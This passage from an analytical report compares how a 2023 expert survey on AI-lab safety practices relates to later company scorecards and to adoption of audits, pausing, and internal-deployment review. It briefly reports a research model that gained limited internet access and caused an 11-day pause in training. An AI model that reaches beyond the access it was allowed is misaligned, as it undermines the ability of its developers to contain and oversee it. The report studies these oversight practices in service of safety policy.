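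The comparison also does not show that officials ignored the panel, because the documents run only to 20 January 2026, about two months after the panel's last round, and the panel's paper came out later that year. At least three of the people who ran the panel also worked on the comparison, so it is an example of researchers applying their own results. It is too early to say whether policymakers will act on the panel's findings.

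### From lists to scorecards

The UK Government called its list a "potential menu", did not recommend any particular combination of practices, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. Researchers soon used the list to grade companies anyway. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, treated it as 42 best practices and compared them with the policies of six companies.

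Fifteen researchers took part in this review, published by Cambridge. For each of 42 practices, they gave a company two points for clearly meeting it, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to meet it, so the maximum was 84 points. Anthropic came first with 82 per cent, which is a share of the points, not of the practices met. If it earned 69 points, it could have clearly met as few as 27 practices (64 per cent) and possibly met the other 15.

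All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". The reviewers suggested that this practice might be too vague, since a company could meet it with very little research. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data.

Stelling and colleagues, whose project was based at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against a much more demanding list of 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cite the 2023 survey as evidence that experts broadly support many of the practices in the criteria, but the survey's ratings did not determine the criteria or their weights.

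The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses 37 indicators to grade nine companies. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, on military uses of AI and on safety incidents. It took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI but had its own panel of seven experts do the grading. The index is therefore indirectly connected to the 2023 survey, through a list that cites the survey as support.

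The table shows the results for the six companies in the Cambridge review.

| Company | UK practices, 2023 | SaferAI criteria, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% | Not graded |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% | C |
| Amazon | 58% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 48% | 21% | D+ |

The lower percentages in 2025 do not mean that the companies became less safe, because SaferAI used different criteria and looked only at safety frameworks. The choice of list also affects how the companies rank. Meta came last in 2023, partly because it releases models that anyone can download, which makes misuse harder to monitor. It came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in 2025 because its framework described possible threats in more detail and contained firmer commitments to monitor models after release.

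All three scorecards depend on judgements about how much each practice matters. The Cambridge reviewers gave all 42 practices equal weight, SaferAI's researchers set their own weights, and the institute let each grader decide. Suppose one company publishes excellent reports but refuses audits, and another allows audits but publishes nothing. If reports and audits count equally, each company scores 50 per cent. If audits count three times as much as reports, the first company scores 25 per cent and the second 75 per cent. A Delphi panel could help set these weights by rating how much each practice reduces risk, before anyone knows how the companies will score.

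SaferAI also calculated that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 51 per cent, compared with a median of 18 per cent. Each commitment behind that figure already appears in at least one company's framework, which is useful evidence of feasibility. A panel could show its members such examples before asking whether a practice is feasible.

A company may not keep the commitments in its framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public report on a model's tests and limits), despite having committed to share its test results. xAI had also removed specific danger thresholds from a draft of its framework, and Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests. Conversely, a company with good internal practices can receive a low score because it publishes little about them.

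The same people appear repeatedly in this work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh answered the 2023 survey before leading the Cambridge review, and two of the survey's authors commented on the review. Stuart Russell and Robert Trager also answered the survey and were among the seven graders for the 2026 index. Ideas can easily spread among them without anyone citing a survey, so the lists are not independent.

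### Whether highly rated practices spread

If the 2023 ratings predicted adoption, companies should have taken up the most popular practices first. Some later developments do not fit this pattern.

| Practice | 2023 mean | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 1.8 | OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations in November 2026 |
| Pausing when dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 | Four leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause by mid-2026 |
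| A chief risk officer | 1.4 | Only Anthropic's framework, out of 12, described a similar role |
| Treating internal deployments like external ones | 1.0 | California's law covers internal use, and OpenAI reviews models before staff use |

#### Internal deployment

An internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, for example to write code. The survey's statement that labs should treat internal deployments like external ones, including by assessing the risks first, ranked 45th out of 50. But the UK list that year suggested that some models might need security measures before employees use them. The questions in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) covered safeguards for broad internal use, such as logging all inputs and outputs. California's SB 53 then required developers' published frameworks to cover internal deployments.

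In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a model had revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access while it added new tests and monitoring. That month, the Future of Life Institute recommended in its index that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a required review before a model moves from research to staff use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The change is therefore much more likely a response to experience with failures than to a survey from 2023.

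This doesn't prove the survey's respondents wrong, since a mean of 1.0 indicates that they somewhat agreed on average. Some may have wanted a review before staff use but thought that treating internal and external use "similarly" went too far, and OpenAI's review need not be as strict as the one before a public release. Models have also changed since 2023, when one that wrote code for employees may have seemed a minor risk. A model that works for long periods without supervision has many more chances to cause harm. A panel would need to rate such a practice again as the technology changes.

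#### Pausing

Pausing was among the better-supported practices in 2023, but companies have become less willing to promise it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time under rules everyone can verify.

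The 2023 statement did not specify whether a lab should pause if its rivals continue. Workshop participants had already noted that labs might give up profits for safety only if other labs did the same. A new panel should rate pausing alone and pausing together as separate items.

Companies sometimes pause without a prior agreement. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Pausing briefly after a specific failure seems easier for a company than promising in advance to stop for as long as necessary.

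#### Third-party audits

A company can adopt a popular practice, such as audits, only in part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to offer much more restricted access than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

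Whether OpenAI's pilot counts as adoption depends on how much access auditors need. The 2023 statement was only that labs should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models. A company could satisfy it by letting outsiders run a few tests or by giving them full access to the model and its records. The pilot would be much easier to judge against the experts' standard if a panel had rated specific levels of access.

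#### A fairer test

These four practices are too few to measure how well the ratings predict adoption, and other examples might suggest the opposite. Including red teaming, which scored 1.8 in 2023, would make the ratings look like better predictors, but the practice was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before anyone rated it.

A fairer test would cover all 50 statements. Without knowing the survey's ratings, researchers would record which companies followed each practice in early 2023 and which follow it now. They could then check whether highly rated practices spread faster among companies that had not already adopted them. Even a strong link would not prove that the survey caused the change, because experts and companies may have responded to the same events. To show that it did, researchers would need drafts, meeting notes or interviews in which decision-makers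 explained what had changed their minds.
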